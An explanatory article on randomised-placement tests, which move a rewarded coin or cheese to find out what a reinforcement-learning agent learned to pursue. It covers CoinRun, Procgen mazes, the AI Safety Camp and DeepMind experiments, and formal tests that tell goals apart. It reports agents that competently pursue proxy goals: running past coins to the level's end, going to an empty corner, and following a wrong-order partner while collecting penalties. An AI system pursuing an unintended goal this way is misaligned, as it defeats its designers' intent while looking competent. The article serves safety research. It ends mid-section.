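# Randomised-placement tests: moving a rewarded object to find out what a trained agent has learned to pursue

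## What is a randomised-placement test?

A randomised-placement test is an experiment on an artificial agent that has learned a task by trial and error. Throughout training, the rewarded object stays in one place. The experimenters then move it and watch where the agent goes. The agent has learned something about the object if it goes to the object, and something about position if it goes to the old place.

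A simple example is a corridor of nine squares, numbered from left to right. A program starts every attempt on the fifth square and can step left or right. During training, a coin is always on the ninth square, and reaching it earns one point. After enough attempts, the program walks straight to the coin. It could be following either of two rules, "walk to the coin" or "walk right", and nothing in training favours either, because both produce the same move on every square. Another million attempts with the coin in the same place would not show which rule the program had learned, but moving the coin would. If the coin is on the second square, a program that walks to the coin goes left and earns the point, while a program that walks right ends up at the right-hand wall and earns nothing.

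Some placements of the coin would not show which rule the agent had learned. If the coin were on the seventh square, for example, an agent following either rule would reach it. An agent that walks to the far wall could be following "walk right" or "go to the ninth square", and only a longer corridor would distinguish those two rules.

The ninth square is the training place, where the agent found the coin during training. Reaching the coin is the intended goal, which the designers wanted and rewarded. Walking right is a proxy goal, a different goal that earns the same reward as long as the coin stays in that square.

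### Agents, rewards and levels

The program in the corridor is an agent, and the rule by which it acts is its policy. A policy is usually a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and gives a probability for each action. A reward is a number the environment returns when something the designers care about happens. An episode is one attempt, from the start until the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many episodes so that the agent collects more reward. In the corridor, an untrained agent steps left and right about equally often. Some episodes end at the coin by luck, and the learning algorithm makes the steps that led there more probable. After enough episodes, the agent steps right nearly every time.

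Many of the agents in these experiments have two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy and chooses the actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the present situation s, counting later rewards for less:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over the ways the episode might continue, and γ is a number slightly below 1. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) set γ to 0.999 for a game in which a very good player needs 50 to 500 steps to finish a level. A coin 500 steps away then counts for about 61% of its full reward. If γ were 0.99, it would count for less than 1%, and the agent would have little to learn from.

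During training the critic is a yardstick: when an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the algorithm makes that action more probable. The actor does not consult the critic when it picks a move, however. jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, point out that the two can therefore diverge, with the actor choosing moves that the critic rates as poor. (The first name is the forum name of Jack Koch.)

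A level is one generated instance of a game, with its own layout and object positions. A generator builds each level from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. This seed is easily confused with the training seed, which fixes the random choices of one training run. Changing the training seed gives a different agent from the same procedure. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), when two learned rules do equally well in training, random effects such as the network's starting parameters help determine which one emerges. A claim about the training procedure therefore needs evidence from several agents trained with different seeds, not just one agent that runs past a coin.

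The test uses the same game, actions and reward as training, but a different rule for placing the object. The agent stops learning before the test starts, so its behaviour reflects what it learned in training rather than what it could learn from a few failed attempts.

### Wrong goal, lost skill or wrong reward

An agent can miss a moved coin for more than one reason. If the program in the corridor walks directly to the ninth square while the coin lies on the second, this is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in new situations after training on a correct reward. The program might instead move back and forth between the fifth and sixth squares until time runs out because the picture is unfamiliar. That is a capability failure, which gives almost no evidence about what the program had learned to pursue.

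Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent. It moves through a three-dimensional world and must visit coloured spheres in an order that it does not know at the start. In training, it learns to follow a scripted bot that visits the spheres in the correct order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the bot with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe its past rewards. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The competent agent did much worse than a broken one, which is the main reason safety researchers distinguish the two failures.

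A badly specified reward is a separate problem from goal misgeneralization. Suppose the designers of the corridor had given a point for every step to the right, thinking this was equivalent to rewarding the coin. A program that moved right, away from a coin on the second square, would then be doing what they rewarded, and its score would stay high. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct and the agent scores badly by it in the test. Rewriting the reward would not help, since "one point for the coin" already matches what the designers intended.

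It is natural to say that the agent that turns left values the coin and the agent that turns right does not. For now, "values" means only that the agent's behaviour is directed at something. The technical literature also uses "value" for the critic's estimate, which is a different thing. Shah and colleagues define a goal in a similarly minimal way, by whether the agent's behaviour amounts to performing some task well. Their definition does not require the agent to represent the goal internally or desire it. Whether "value" can ever mean more than this for such an agent is a question for after the experiments.

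### CoinRun and the Procgen games

The best-known test of this kind uses CoinRun, a platform game that OpenAI built for another purpose, to measure how well agents play levels they haven't trained on. Researchers used to train a game-playing agent on a set of levels and then grade it on the same levels, so it could score well by memorising them. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, which announced the game, compared this to grading an ordinary machine-learning system on its own training data. CoinRun can generate a practically endless supply of levels, so researchers could train an agent on some and test it on others.

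The agent's character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right. Saws, pacing enemies and chasms lie between them, and touching any of these hazards is fatal. The coin is the only source of reward. An episode ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

Cobbe and colleagues trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, then tested all of them on new levels. With the better of two network designs, agents trained on 100 levels solved 99% of those levels but only 67% of the new ones. Agents trained on the unlimited supply solved 98% of the new levels.

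The 98% score does not show that the agent had learned to pursue coins. An agent that had only learned to run right and stay alive could have scored the same, because every new level also ended in a coin. The experiment drew its training and test levels from the same distribution, which was the correct design for measuring memorisation but meant that it could not separate the coin from the right-hand end. A later paper from the same group suggests that the coin itself may matter little. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) trained policies with their observations blanked out to find what score an agent could get without seeing anything. In CoinRun they put that score at 5 out of a possible 10, which amounts to reaching the coin in about half the levels.

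CoinRun suits a randomised-placement test for two reasons. The coin is always at the same end of the level, so an agent can learn the proxy goal of heading for that end. Nearly everything else varies, including the number of sections, their length and height, the crates and the hazards. An agent cannot memorise thousands of such levels and has to learn a general skill at jumping and dodging. That skill should still work when testers move the coin, because the hazards are of the same kind. If the agent then misses the coin, lack of skill is a less likely explanation, though still a possible one.

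The original paper also includes a variant, CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins scattered at random over the level. Agents sometimes have to retrace their steps, so running right would not have been enough. The proxy goal in plain CoinRun comes from one design choice, which its makers had no reason to worry about at the time.

CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in the Procgen Benchmark, the subject of the 2020 paper. Procgen is meant to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen and how much experience they need in order to learn. The recommended procedure for the first measurement is to train on 500 levels and test on the full range. In an experiment that is also relevant to placement tests, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels that always came in the same sequence. The agents seemed to make good progress over the first several levels, but when the levels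 came in random order, the agents proved to have learned almost nothing general about the games. An agent can rely on whatever stays constant in training, and its training score will not reveal this.

In Maze, another Procgen game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze of between 3 by 3 and 25 by 25 squares. The standard game places the cheese at random, so experimenters who want it in a fixed place during training have to modify the game. In Heist, also from Procgen, the player collects coloured keys to open the locks around a gem. The Procgen version of CoinRun is considerably harder than the original because it leaves out the character's speed, which the original painted into a corner of the picture.

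### Where the test and its name came from

The proposals appeared on AI safety research forums in September 2019. They concerned "inner alignment", the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers trained it on. An early post, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, suggested looking for situations in which a model competently pursues a proxy but does badly by the true reward. On 23 September, *Towards an empirical investigation of inner alignment*, by Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), described a more developed version. An agent would learn to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. The experimenters would then give it a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might fail to find its way, go to the end, or navigate expertly to the arrow.

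In this first version, the place was the intended goal and the object was the proxy, the reverse of their roles in the corridor. One reader of the post said they were unsure which of the two the agent was supposed to reach. The agent's path shows only which one it went to, and whether that counts as a mistake depends on what the designers wanted.

evhub also saw an objection coming. If the experimenters build a training environment in which two goals earn exactly the same reward, nobody should be very surprised when the agent picks up the wrong one. He thought a good part of the problem was contained in that very observation, but he wanted a demonstration in an environment that nobody had rigged. The corridor is plainly open to the objection, and so is a maze in which the experimenters have pinned the cheese to a corner. CoinRun is less so, since the coin was at the right-hand end before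 anyone thought of this use for it.

A few days later Matthew Barnett, whom jbkjr and Langosco credit with the idea, proposed a game of keys and chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. In training, keys are scarce and chests plentiful, so "collect keys" is nearly as good a goal as "open chests". In the test, keys are plentiful and chests scarce, so an agent that pursues keys spends time collecting more than it can use. Barnett suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written programs, an ideal key collector and an ideal chest opener, to see which it resembled. This test varies the number of objects rather than their placement, but it follows the same logic of finding a proxy that works in training and then changing the conditions until it stops working.

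The first experiments appeared in June 2021. Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey adapted CoinRun, Maze and Heist as a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for AI safety research projects. jbkjr and Langosco reported that the CoinRun agent generally ran on to the end of the level when the coin was elsewhere, and that the maze agent went to the corner where the cheese used to be. Jacob Hilton, who co-authored Procgen, replied that there was "no doubt" that the CoinRun agent could be described as heading for the end of the level. He had reservations about the team's attempt to look inside the network, in which they had studied a model trained on the original CoinRun in levels based on the Procgen version.

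The team called what they had found an "objective robustness failure", as opposed to a capability robustness failure, in which the agent stops doing anything useful. The present name, "goal misgeneralization", came from Rohin Shah, first author of the 2022 paper on the wrong-order partner. Koch, Langosco and their colleagues then adopted it so that the field would not have two terms for one phenomenon, and to prevent confusion with a misspecified reward. The older term invited that confusion because "objective" is also the usual word for what a training process optimises. There was nothing wrong with the training objective in these experiments.

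## Which placements can tell two goals apart?

"Walk to the coin" and "walk right" are two hypotheses about the same program. A placement of the coin helps to choose between them only if they predict different moves. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty. An observer watches an agent and tries to work out its reward function, the rule that gives a number to each situation the agent can be in, but many reward functions usually fit the observed behaviour.

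Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the harmless reasons that behaviour can fail to identify a reward function from a serious one. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four squares lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, but the two sets differ only in their scale and zero point. Observation also can't rule out that an agent gets the same reward everywhere, because such an agent might do anything. They call both cases representational unidentifiability. The serious cause is experimental unidentifiability, where two reward functions make the same behaviour optimal in every situation observed so far but call for different behaviour somewhere else. Observing the agent in a new situation can separate them, but watching it for longer in the same situations cannot.

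Their example is an agent in a walled grid that takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. The only reward may be at x, or there may also be a smaller reward at another square, y, which the agent passes through whenever a shortest path to x runs that way. The observer then rebuilds the walls. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. Such a choice also gives a rough measure of the rewards' relative size. If the agent stays where it arrives and each step of delay shrinks a reward by a factor of 0.8, then preferring y at 4 steps to x at 11 means that y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of x.

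Let K(E, π) be the set of reward functions for which the observed policy π is optimal in environment E. After several experiments, the remaining candidates are the reward functions that belong to every one of these sets. Repeating an environment rules out no more candidates, because it produces the same set again. If an observer could redesign the environment at will, the number of experiments needed would grow only with the logarithm of the number of squares. Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls on a 10 by 10 grid. Every method that used a single maze misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5, when the largest reward was 10. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) takes a similar approach, using several tasks instead of several mazes.

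A randomised-placement test is an experiment of this kind that varies the object's position. But the learning algorithm had the same problem as the observer. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which grew out of the AI Safety Camp experiments, points out that an agent may not meet situations that separate the two goals until the test begins.

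### Distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this into a definition that applies to one level at a time. They use it to study which training methods prevent goal misgeneralization, but it is also useful for planning a test. Write R for the intended goal, R̃ for the proxy goal, and Vᴿ(π; θ) for the discounted reward that a policy π can expect in level θ under goal R. The level is non-distinguishing if

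arg max V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ arg max V^R(π; θ)

The left side is the set of policies that are optimal for the proxy, and the right side is the set that are optimal for the intended goal. Every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so an agent that learned the wrong goal loses no reward.

A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than some amount C:

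V^R(π; θ) < max V^R − C, for some π in arg max V^R̃(π; θ)

When C is 0, every level belongs to one of the two classes. A larger C leaves out levels where pursuing the proxy loses very little true reward.

The main example is a mouse in a 13 by 13 maze with randomly placed walls. The intended goal is to reach a piece of cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. Discounting makes shorter routes worth more. If the cheese is in the top left corner, both goals have the same shortest route, so the level is non-distinguishing. The level is distinguishing if the cheese is in the bottom right corner and the mouse starts in the middle, because a mouse that walks to the top left and stays there gets no reward.

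Moving the cheese does not always distinguish a mouse that wants the cheese from one that is heading for the corner. Suppose the cheese lies halfway along a passage, every shortest route to the corner runs through that passage, and the episode continues after the mouse has eaten. Both mice then reach the cheese equally quickly. The level is non-distinguishing, so reaching the cheese is not evidence that the mouse is pursuing it rather than the corner. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) raise this doubt about an agent that had collected a good share of the moved coins: it may have aimed for them or picked them up "in passing".

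A level counts as distinguishing if it has two equally short routes to the corner and only one crosses the cheese, because a mouse heading for the corner could take the route that avoids the cheese. The mouse could also take the route that crosses it, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the longer name "possibly proxy distinguishing".

Whether a placement distinguishes two goals also depends on when the episode ends. In one version of the maze, it ends as soon as the mouse takes the cheese, so cheese that blocks the only passage to the corner makes the corner unreachable. No policy can then earn any reward under the proxy, so all policies tie for best. Because that includes a policy that avoids the cheese, the level counts as distinguishing. A tester would still learn little from it, because a mouse heading for the corner would probably walk down the passage as usual and run into the cheese.

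This mismatch arises because the definition concerns whether training in a level could discourage the proxy, so it treats the two goals unequally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish four cases: the two sets of best policies can be identical, one can lie inside the other, they can partly overlap, or they can have nothing in common. A level is non-distinguishing when the sets are identical or when the proxy's set lies inside the intended goal's. For example, if walls completely seal off the cheese, every policy earns zero and is therefore "best" for the intended goal, so no amount of training there would discourage a run to the corner. Yet a tester who sees the mouse run to the corner has learned something, since a mouse that wanted only cheese would have no particular reason to go there.

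What a tester needs is a distinguishing placement, a position of the object for which pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the proxy goal call for different behaviour. The safest choice is a level where the two sets of best policies have nothing in common, because no route can then be a perfect pursuit of both goals. A whole test can be written in the same terms. If π^R is a policy that does best by R, Armstrong and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by two conditions, one for each set of levels:

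- on the training levels, π ≈ π^R̃ ≈ π^R
- on the test levels, π ≈ π^R̃, which differs from π^R

The agent behaves throughout as if it were pursuing the proxy, but an agent pursuing the intended goal would behave the same way only in training.

### Weighing ten episodes

These definitions apply to perfect policies, but trained agents make mistakes. A single wrong turn by a mouse does not refute a hypothesis about its goal, so testers have to compare how probable its behaviour is under each hypothesis.

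Suppose a maze has a junction where one branch leads to the cheese and the other to the corner. To use invented numbers, the mouse takes the cheese branch with probability 0.9 under the object hypothesis and 0.1 under the position hypothesis. Each time it takes the cheese branch, the evidence favours the object hypothesis by a factor of nine, and each time it takes the corner branch, the evidence favours the position hypothesis by the same factor.

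Suppose the mouse goes to the corner in 7 of 10 distinguishing levels and to the cheese in the other 3. The likelihood ratio, the probability of all ten results under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other, is

(0.9⁷ × 0.1³) / (0.1⁷ × 0.9³) = 9⁷ / 9³ = 9⁴ = 6,561

in favour of position. Someone who began by thinking the object hypothesis a hundred times as probable should now think the position hypothesis about 66 times as probable. In a non-distinguishing level both hypotheses give the same branch a probability of 0.9, and the ratio is 1 to 1. A thousand such levels also give 1 to 1.

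The figure of 6,561 depends on assumptions that real tests often break. It treats the ten episodes as independent, but if the agent always makes the same move in the same situation, ten replays of one maze are a single observation, which gives only 9 to 1. Ten different mazes may also share a feature that confuses the result. If the corner branch is the wider one in all of them, "take the wider branch" explains the results equally well. Ten episodes with one agent are also evidence about that agent only.

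The strength of the evidence also depends heavily on the probability of 0.9. If each hypothesis predicted its own branch with a probability of only 0.6, the same seven results out of ten would favour position by about 5 to 1. A tester can estimate the error rate from levels in which the agent's destination is not in doubt, but the rate may be higher in unfamiliar levels.

The calculation also considers only two hypotheses. Seven out of ten fits both poorly, since each predicts about nine choices of its own branch. A mouse that chose either branch with equal probability would produce these ten results about twice as often as a mouse following the position hypothesis. The large ratio shows that the position hypothesis fits the results much better than the object hypothesis, but it doesn't show that either is right.

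An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that two hypotheses can be too few. Their agent collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. They trained it on 25-step episodes in which monsters were nearly always present, so it could have learned to prefer shields always or only when there was danger. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and went on collecting shields. It took more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, but it still collected some apples. Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum between these two preferences.

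### Agents and devices

A rival explanation is that the agent is no longer pursuing anything. Langosco and colleagues try to make the distinction between goal misgeneralization and capability failure exact, using a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018). The method builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people explain some things by their mechanism and others by what they seem to want. The path of a falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground. For a program that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is a far shorter explanation than a list of its network's weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

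The method compares two ways of predicting a path through a grid. Langosco and colleagues use one version of it.

1. List the possible goals. Each accessible square s gives one reward function, worth 1 at s and 0 elsewhere, and all of them start with equal weight.
2. For each goal, calculate the probability of the path if the agent picks a best move towards that goal with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so that nobody has to decide in advance how careful the agent is.
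3. Average the results over all the goals. This gives p_agt(τ), the probability of the path if an agent produced it.
4. Do the same for devices. A device is a table of reflexes, which takes in only the kind of cell directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal) and gives a move. Averaging over all such tables, again with room for error, gives p_dev(τ).
5. Compare the two. Orseau and colleagues give each explanation a prior probability of one half, so the probability that the path came from an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

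A policy then undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns a low reward in the test and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its paths. Both conditions are necessary because a high reward would mean that nothing had gone wrong, and paths that fit a device better than an agent would suggest a capability failure.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on paths they had drawn themselves. It classed a direct walk to a coloured balloon as the path of an agent, and did the same for a clumsy walk that took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. It classed running in circles and following walls as the behaviour of a device. The simple reflex of turning right whenever there is a wall ahead explains the wall-following path better than the idea that the walker "wants to avoid walls".

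To check their definition, Langosco and colleagues applied it to four kinds of path in a 20 by 20 grid. They scripted these paths rather than taking them from a trained network. In the normal case, the path runs from a random start to a fixed goal. In the misgeneralizing case, the goal has moved but the path still runs to its old location. The incapable policy follows a single memorized route from one starting square. From any other square, it moves at random for 50 steps unless it comes across the route, which it then follows to the end. The robust policy takes the shortest path to the goal, wherever it is.

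| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralizing | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Incapable | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The two middle columns use natural logarithms, and a smaller number means a more probable path. For the misgeneralizing path, the difference of 15.9 means odds of several million to one in favour of an agent. Numbers in different rows are not comparable, because a longer path is less probable under any description.

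The incapable row is weaker evidence than it looks. A path of 50 moves, each chosen at random from four directions, has a probability of 4⁻⁵⁰, whose negative natural logarithm is 69.3. The device description therefore did no better than random guessing, and the agent description did slightly worse. The method classified the path correctly without finding any reflex that explained it. Orseau and colleagues' own random walk gave a similar result, with a probability of 0.92 for a device.

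The misgeneralizing and robust paths both score 0.9999 in the last column, but they differ in reward. To find out which goal the misgeneralizing path served, one has to weigh each individual goal by how well it predicts the path. Experimental unidentifiability is a problem here too, because a path that stops at one square may also be the start of a shortest path to a square further on. In the same way, a walk to the end of the corridor fits both "walk right" and "go to the ninth square".

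Simple proxies such as "walk right" pose a further difficulty because they are easy to describe as reflexes, in this case stepping right whatever is ahead. In a bare corridor, the method would give little reason to classify the program that started this discussion as an agent rather than a device, so its behaviour might not count as goal misgeneralization. CoinRun and mazes are better tests because reaching the end takes jumps and detours that no short table of reflexes would produce. But nobody has done the calculation for them. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that it is hard to draw up a sensible list of possible goals. For their video games, they relied on watching what the agents did.

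### Could the agent have reached the object?

Shah and colleagues add a condition that the agents-and-devices definition lacks. They say goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, a model has the capabilities needed for the intended task but does not perform it well, and instead performs some other task well. They count a model as capable of a task if it could become good at the task with little further training compared with learning it from scratch. They call this definition of capability provisional.

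The two definitions of goal misgeneralisation can give different results when the coin is on a high ledge. Suppose a CoinRun agent has never learned the jump needed to reach the coin, and runs past the ledge to the end of the level. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralisation because the agent acted competently and earned no reward. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it depends on whether the agent could quickly learn to reach the ledge. If it could not, the run is a capability failure and does not show that the agent would have ignored a coin within its reach.

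Their condition is the better guide for a tester, because the test is meant to show what the agent does when it can reach both destinations. It also takes more work to check. A tester could briefly train the agent further with moved coins and see whether it learns to fetch them much faster than a new agent does. An easier precaution is to put the coin only where the agent has already shown it can go. This is harder than it sounds in CoinRun, because an agent that has spent its whole training running right may have had little practice at turning back.

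Shah and colleagues' definition needs no list of goals and no probabilities, and it applies to systems trained without reinforcement learning. But it is looser, because several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour, and almost any behaviour performs some task well. For their own examples, they therefore looked for a non-trivial task on which the model scored nearly perfectly.

### What else the experimenter can change

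Some rival explanations call for changes other than moving the object.

| Change | Explanations it separates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Move the object | Object or position | Coin at a random spot in CoinRun |
| Swap it for other objects | One feature of the object or another | Train with a yellow line, then offer a yellow gem and a red line (Langosco and colleagues) |
| Separate it from a companion | The object or something that always lay beside it | Cheese that always sat on a dish in training, now apart from it (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) |
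| Remove it or make it invisible | A response to the object or a habit that does not need it | An invisible coin in CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) |
| Move the agent's start | A destination or a memorised route | The incapable policy in the 20 by 20 grid |
| Alter the training place | A landmark there or a direction | An end wall that the CoinRun agent can walk through (Langosco and colleagues) |

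In the yellow line and dish experiments, the rewarded object appeared at random places during training too. The agent could not use position as a proxy, so its choice reflects only what the objects look like.

Moving the start can also separate two kinds of positional proxy. Suppose the corridor is extended to fifteen squares, with no coin, and the program starts on the twelfth. It will go left if it has learned to head for the ninth square, and right if it has learned to walk right. From the usual start on the fifth square, the first four steps would be the same in either case.

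Moving a rewarded object both puts it in a new place and removes it from the old one. Suppose a mouse trained to find cheese in a corner wanders when the cheese is moved elsewhere. It may be lost, or it may have learned to pursue only cheese in the corner, so that neither cheese elsewhere nor the empty corner attracts it. To find out, the tester can leave one piece of cheese in the corner and put a second nearer the start, off the route to the corner. A mouse that wants any cheese should take the nearer piece. If the mouse goes to the corner instead, but wanders when the corner is empty, its behaviour depends on the combination of object and place. A test with a single moved piece would not have shown this.

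## What did agents do when the coin and the cheese were moved?

When the AI Safety Camp team moved the coin and the cheese to random places, the CoinRun agents usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, and the maze agents went to the empty corner. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) reported these results. Langosco and colleagues published a revised version at a machine-learning conference in July 2022, adding experiments on what the CoinRun agent was following instead of the coin.

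### How the team trained the agents

The agents saw the games one picture at a time and had no memory of earlier pictures. A shared network extracted features from each picture and passed them to two smaller networks, an actor and a critic. The coin in CoinRun was worth 10 points.

The team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that works in rounds:

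1. The current policy plays 256 copies of the game for 256 steps each, which gives 65,536 steps of experience.
2. The algorithm adjusts the probability of each action, with the critic as its yardstick. A limit discourages changes of more than about a fifth in any one round, because a large change based on a single batch of experience can ruin a good policy.
3. It adjusts the critic so that its predictions come closer to the rewards the agent collected.

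The agents trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million steps, or about 3,050 rounds. This took roughly 30 hours on one graphics processor.

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of how a CoinRun agent's network processes the game, reports that agents trained on 100,000 levels of the original version finished more than 99% of new levels. The agents in the placement test had also trained on that many levels, so an unfamiliar layout alone should rarely have stopped them.

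### Moving the coin

The test levels had new layouts, and the coin was moved to a random spot that the agent could reach. The agent generally ran on to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles and enemies. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident but often missed it. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour with ten training seeds, so it was not a quirk of one agent.

The researchers counted two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. In goal misgeneralization, it missed the coin but reached the end. According to the 2022 paper, they counted capability failures on the training levels and goal misgeneralization on levels where the coin had been moved. The count of capability failures therefore can't show whether the agent kept its skill after the coin was moved. Better evidence is that the agent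 kept reaching the end of the test levels, which takes the same jumps and dodges whether or not a coin is there.

In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues also show a capability failure in CoinRun, which they caused by changing the contrast of the picture. Changing the contrast alters how everything in the game looks, including the hazards, while moving the coin leaves the hazards looking as they did in training.

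The team's third experiment, in the game of keys and chests, suggests that agents trained this way can notice small objects and pursue them by their appearance. The team trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it also tried to reach the pictures of collected keys that the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and it could spend the rest of the episode doing so.

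The team also tested the agent from *Understanding RL Vision*. Its makers had trained it for a different study, using about 2 billion steps, ten times as many as the team used for its own agents. It too ran to the end of the level unless it happened to hit the coin.

The objection that evhub foresaw applies here too, since nothing in training favoured the coin over the end of the level. Koch and colleagues reply that this ambiguity is what makes the problem difficult. Their experiment shows which of two rules, equally successful in training, this training method tends to produce.

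### Moving the cheese

The maze experiment adapted evhub's proposal, with the cheese as the intended goal and the corner as the proxy.

Procgen builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every square walled off from its neighbours and removes walls in random order. It skips any wall between two squares that a path already connects, so the finished maze has exactly one route between any two squares.

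The mouse has only one route to the corner, so a placement can show whether it is pursuing the cheese or the corner only if the cheese lies off that route. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later built a version of the maze in which several routes can be open.

The team trained the mouse with the cheese in the top right corner and tested it in the standard game, which places the cheese at random. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the top right corner. (The 2021 paper says "lower right corner" in two places, but the caption to its own picture of the experiment and the 2022 paper both have the top right.)

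The evidence for the maze is less detailed than for CoinRun. The team measured only average reward, which would be low whether the mouse went to the corner or got lost. The claim that it went to the corner rests on the researchers' observations, some of which they published as videos. Still, the mazes were new to the mouse, so it was unlikely to reach a particular corner by accident.

### DeepMind's replication

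Shah and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, repeated the CoinRun experiment in 2022 with a different kind of agent.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | PPO | V-MPO, another actor-critic method |
| Memory | None | A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next |
| Training levels | 100,000 | Almost 100 million |
| Training seeds | 10 | 10 |
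| Coin's position in the test | A random spot that the agent can reach | A random distance along the level, in steps of 10% of its length |

Shah and colleagues placed each coin by choosing its horizontal position and letting it drop until it landed on something solid. They evaluated the agent from each training seed on 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with the coin at the end again ran to the end, typically ignoring the coin, and scored low. Their scores were nearly the same when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they collected coins only by accident. Agents trained with more varied coin positions did well, so most of the coins must have been within reach.

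The replication helps to rule out lack of memory as the explanation for the original result. An agent without memory has no record of a coin that has left the picture, so it has no reason to turn back for one it has missed. The DeepMind agents had a network that could have stored this information, yet they behaved in the same way. This evidence is not conclusive, because the agents never had to go back for a coin in training and so had no reason to learn to use their memory for that purpose.

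Videos of goal misgeneralization can mislead if researchers publish only the most striking ones. The project page by Shah and colleagues labels its main CoinRun clips as cherry-picked and links to a randomly selected set. In the random set, the agent also dodges monsters and obstacles and goes to the end of the level instead of picking up the coin. The episode then runs out of time with no reward, even though an agent that reaches the end quickly has hundreds of steps left in which it could go back for the coin.

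A few videos are not enough to tell how often this happens, and the scores from 1,000 episodes don't distinguish an agent that fell into a chasm from one that stood at the far wall until the episode ended, since both score zero. The case for goal misgeneralization therefore needs both the low scores and the videos.

### Right, the wall or the place?

Running past the coin shows that the agent was not pursuing it. But at least three other goals would produce the same run: reaching the end wall, reaching the place in front of the wall where the coin used to be, or just moving right.

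In CoinRun, it is hard to tell whether an agent is heading for the place where the coin was in training or for the tall wall beside it. Levels vary in length, so that place is not a fixed distance from the start, and the original agents had no memory, so they could not have counted their steps anyway. *Understanding RL Vision* notes that the agent is always at the centre of the picture, so its position on the screen does not show how far along the level it is. An agent heading for the coin's training place would need something visible to recognise it by, and the wall is the obvious candidate.

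Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. An agent heading for the wall, or for the place in front of it, should stop there or turn back if it overshoots, while one that just moves right should go straight through. Their agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

If the agent had stopped or turned back in just 3% of such encounters, the chance of 114 uninterrupted passages would have been about 3%, assuming independent encounters. The 114 passages come only from episodes in which the agent reached the wall, so they don't show how often it died on the way.

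In the 2021 paper, Koch and colleagues grouped CoinRun and the maze together as "action space proxies" because both agents seemed to have learned a simple way of moving. The 2022 paper distinguishes directional proxies, such as moving right, from location proxies, such as the top right corner of a maze. An agent pursuing a location should stay there once it arrives, whereas a direction has no endpoint. Both proxies can produce the same behaviour until the agent has room to move past the location.

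Moving the coin could not have revealed this difference. It can show that the agent is not pursuing the coin, but identifying what the agent is pursuing requires changing the other possible targets too. The table lists what four hypotheses predict for three changes to CoinRun. The mirrored level is a possible further test that was not part of the published experiments.

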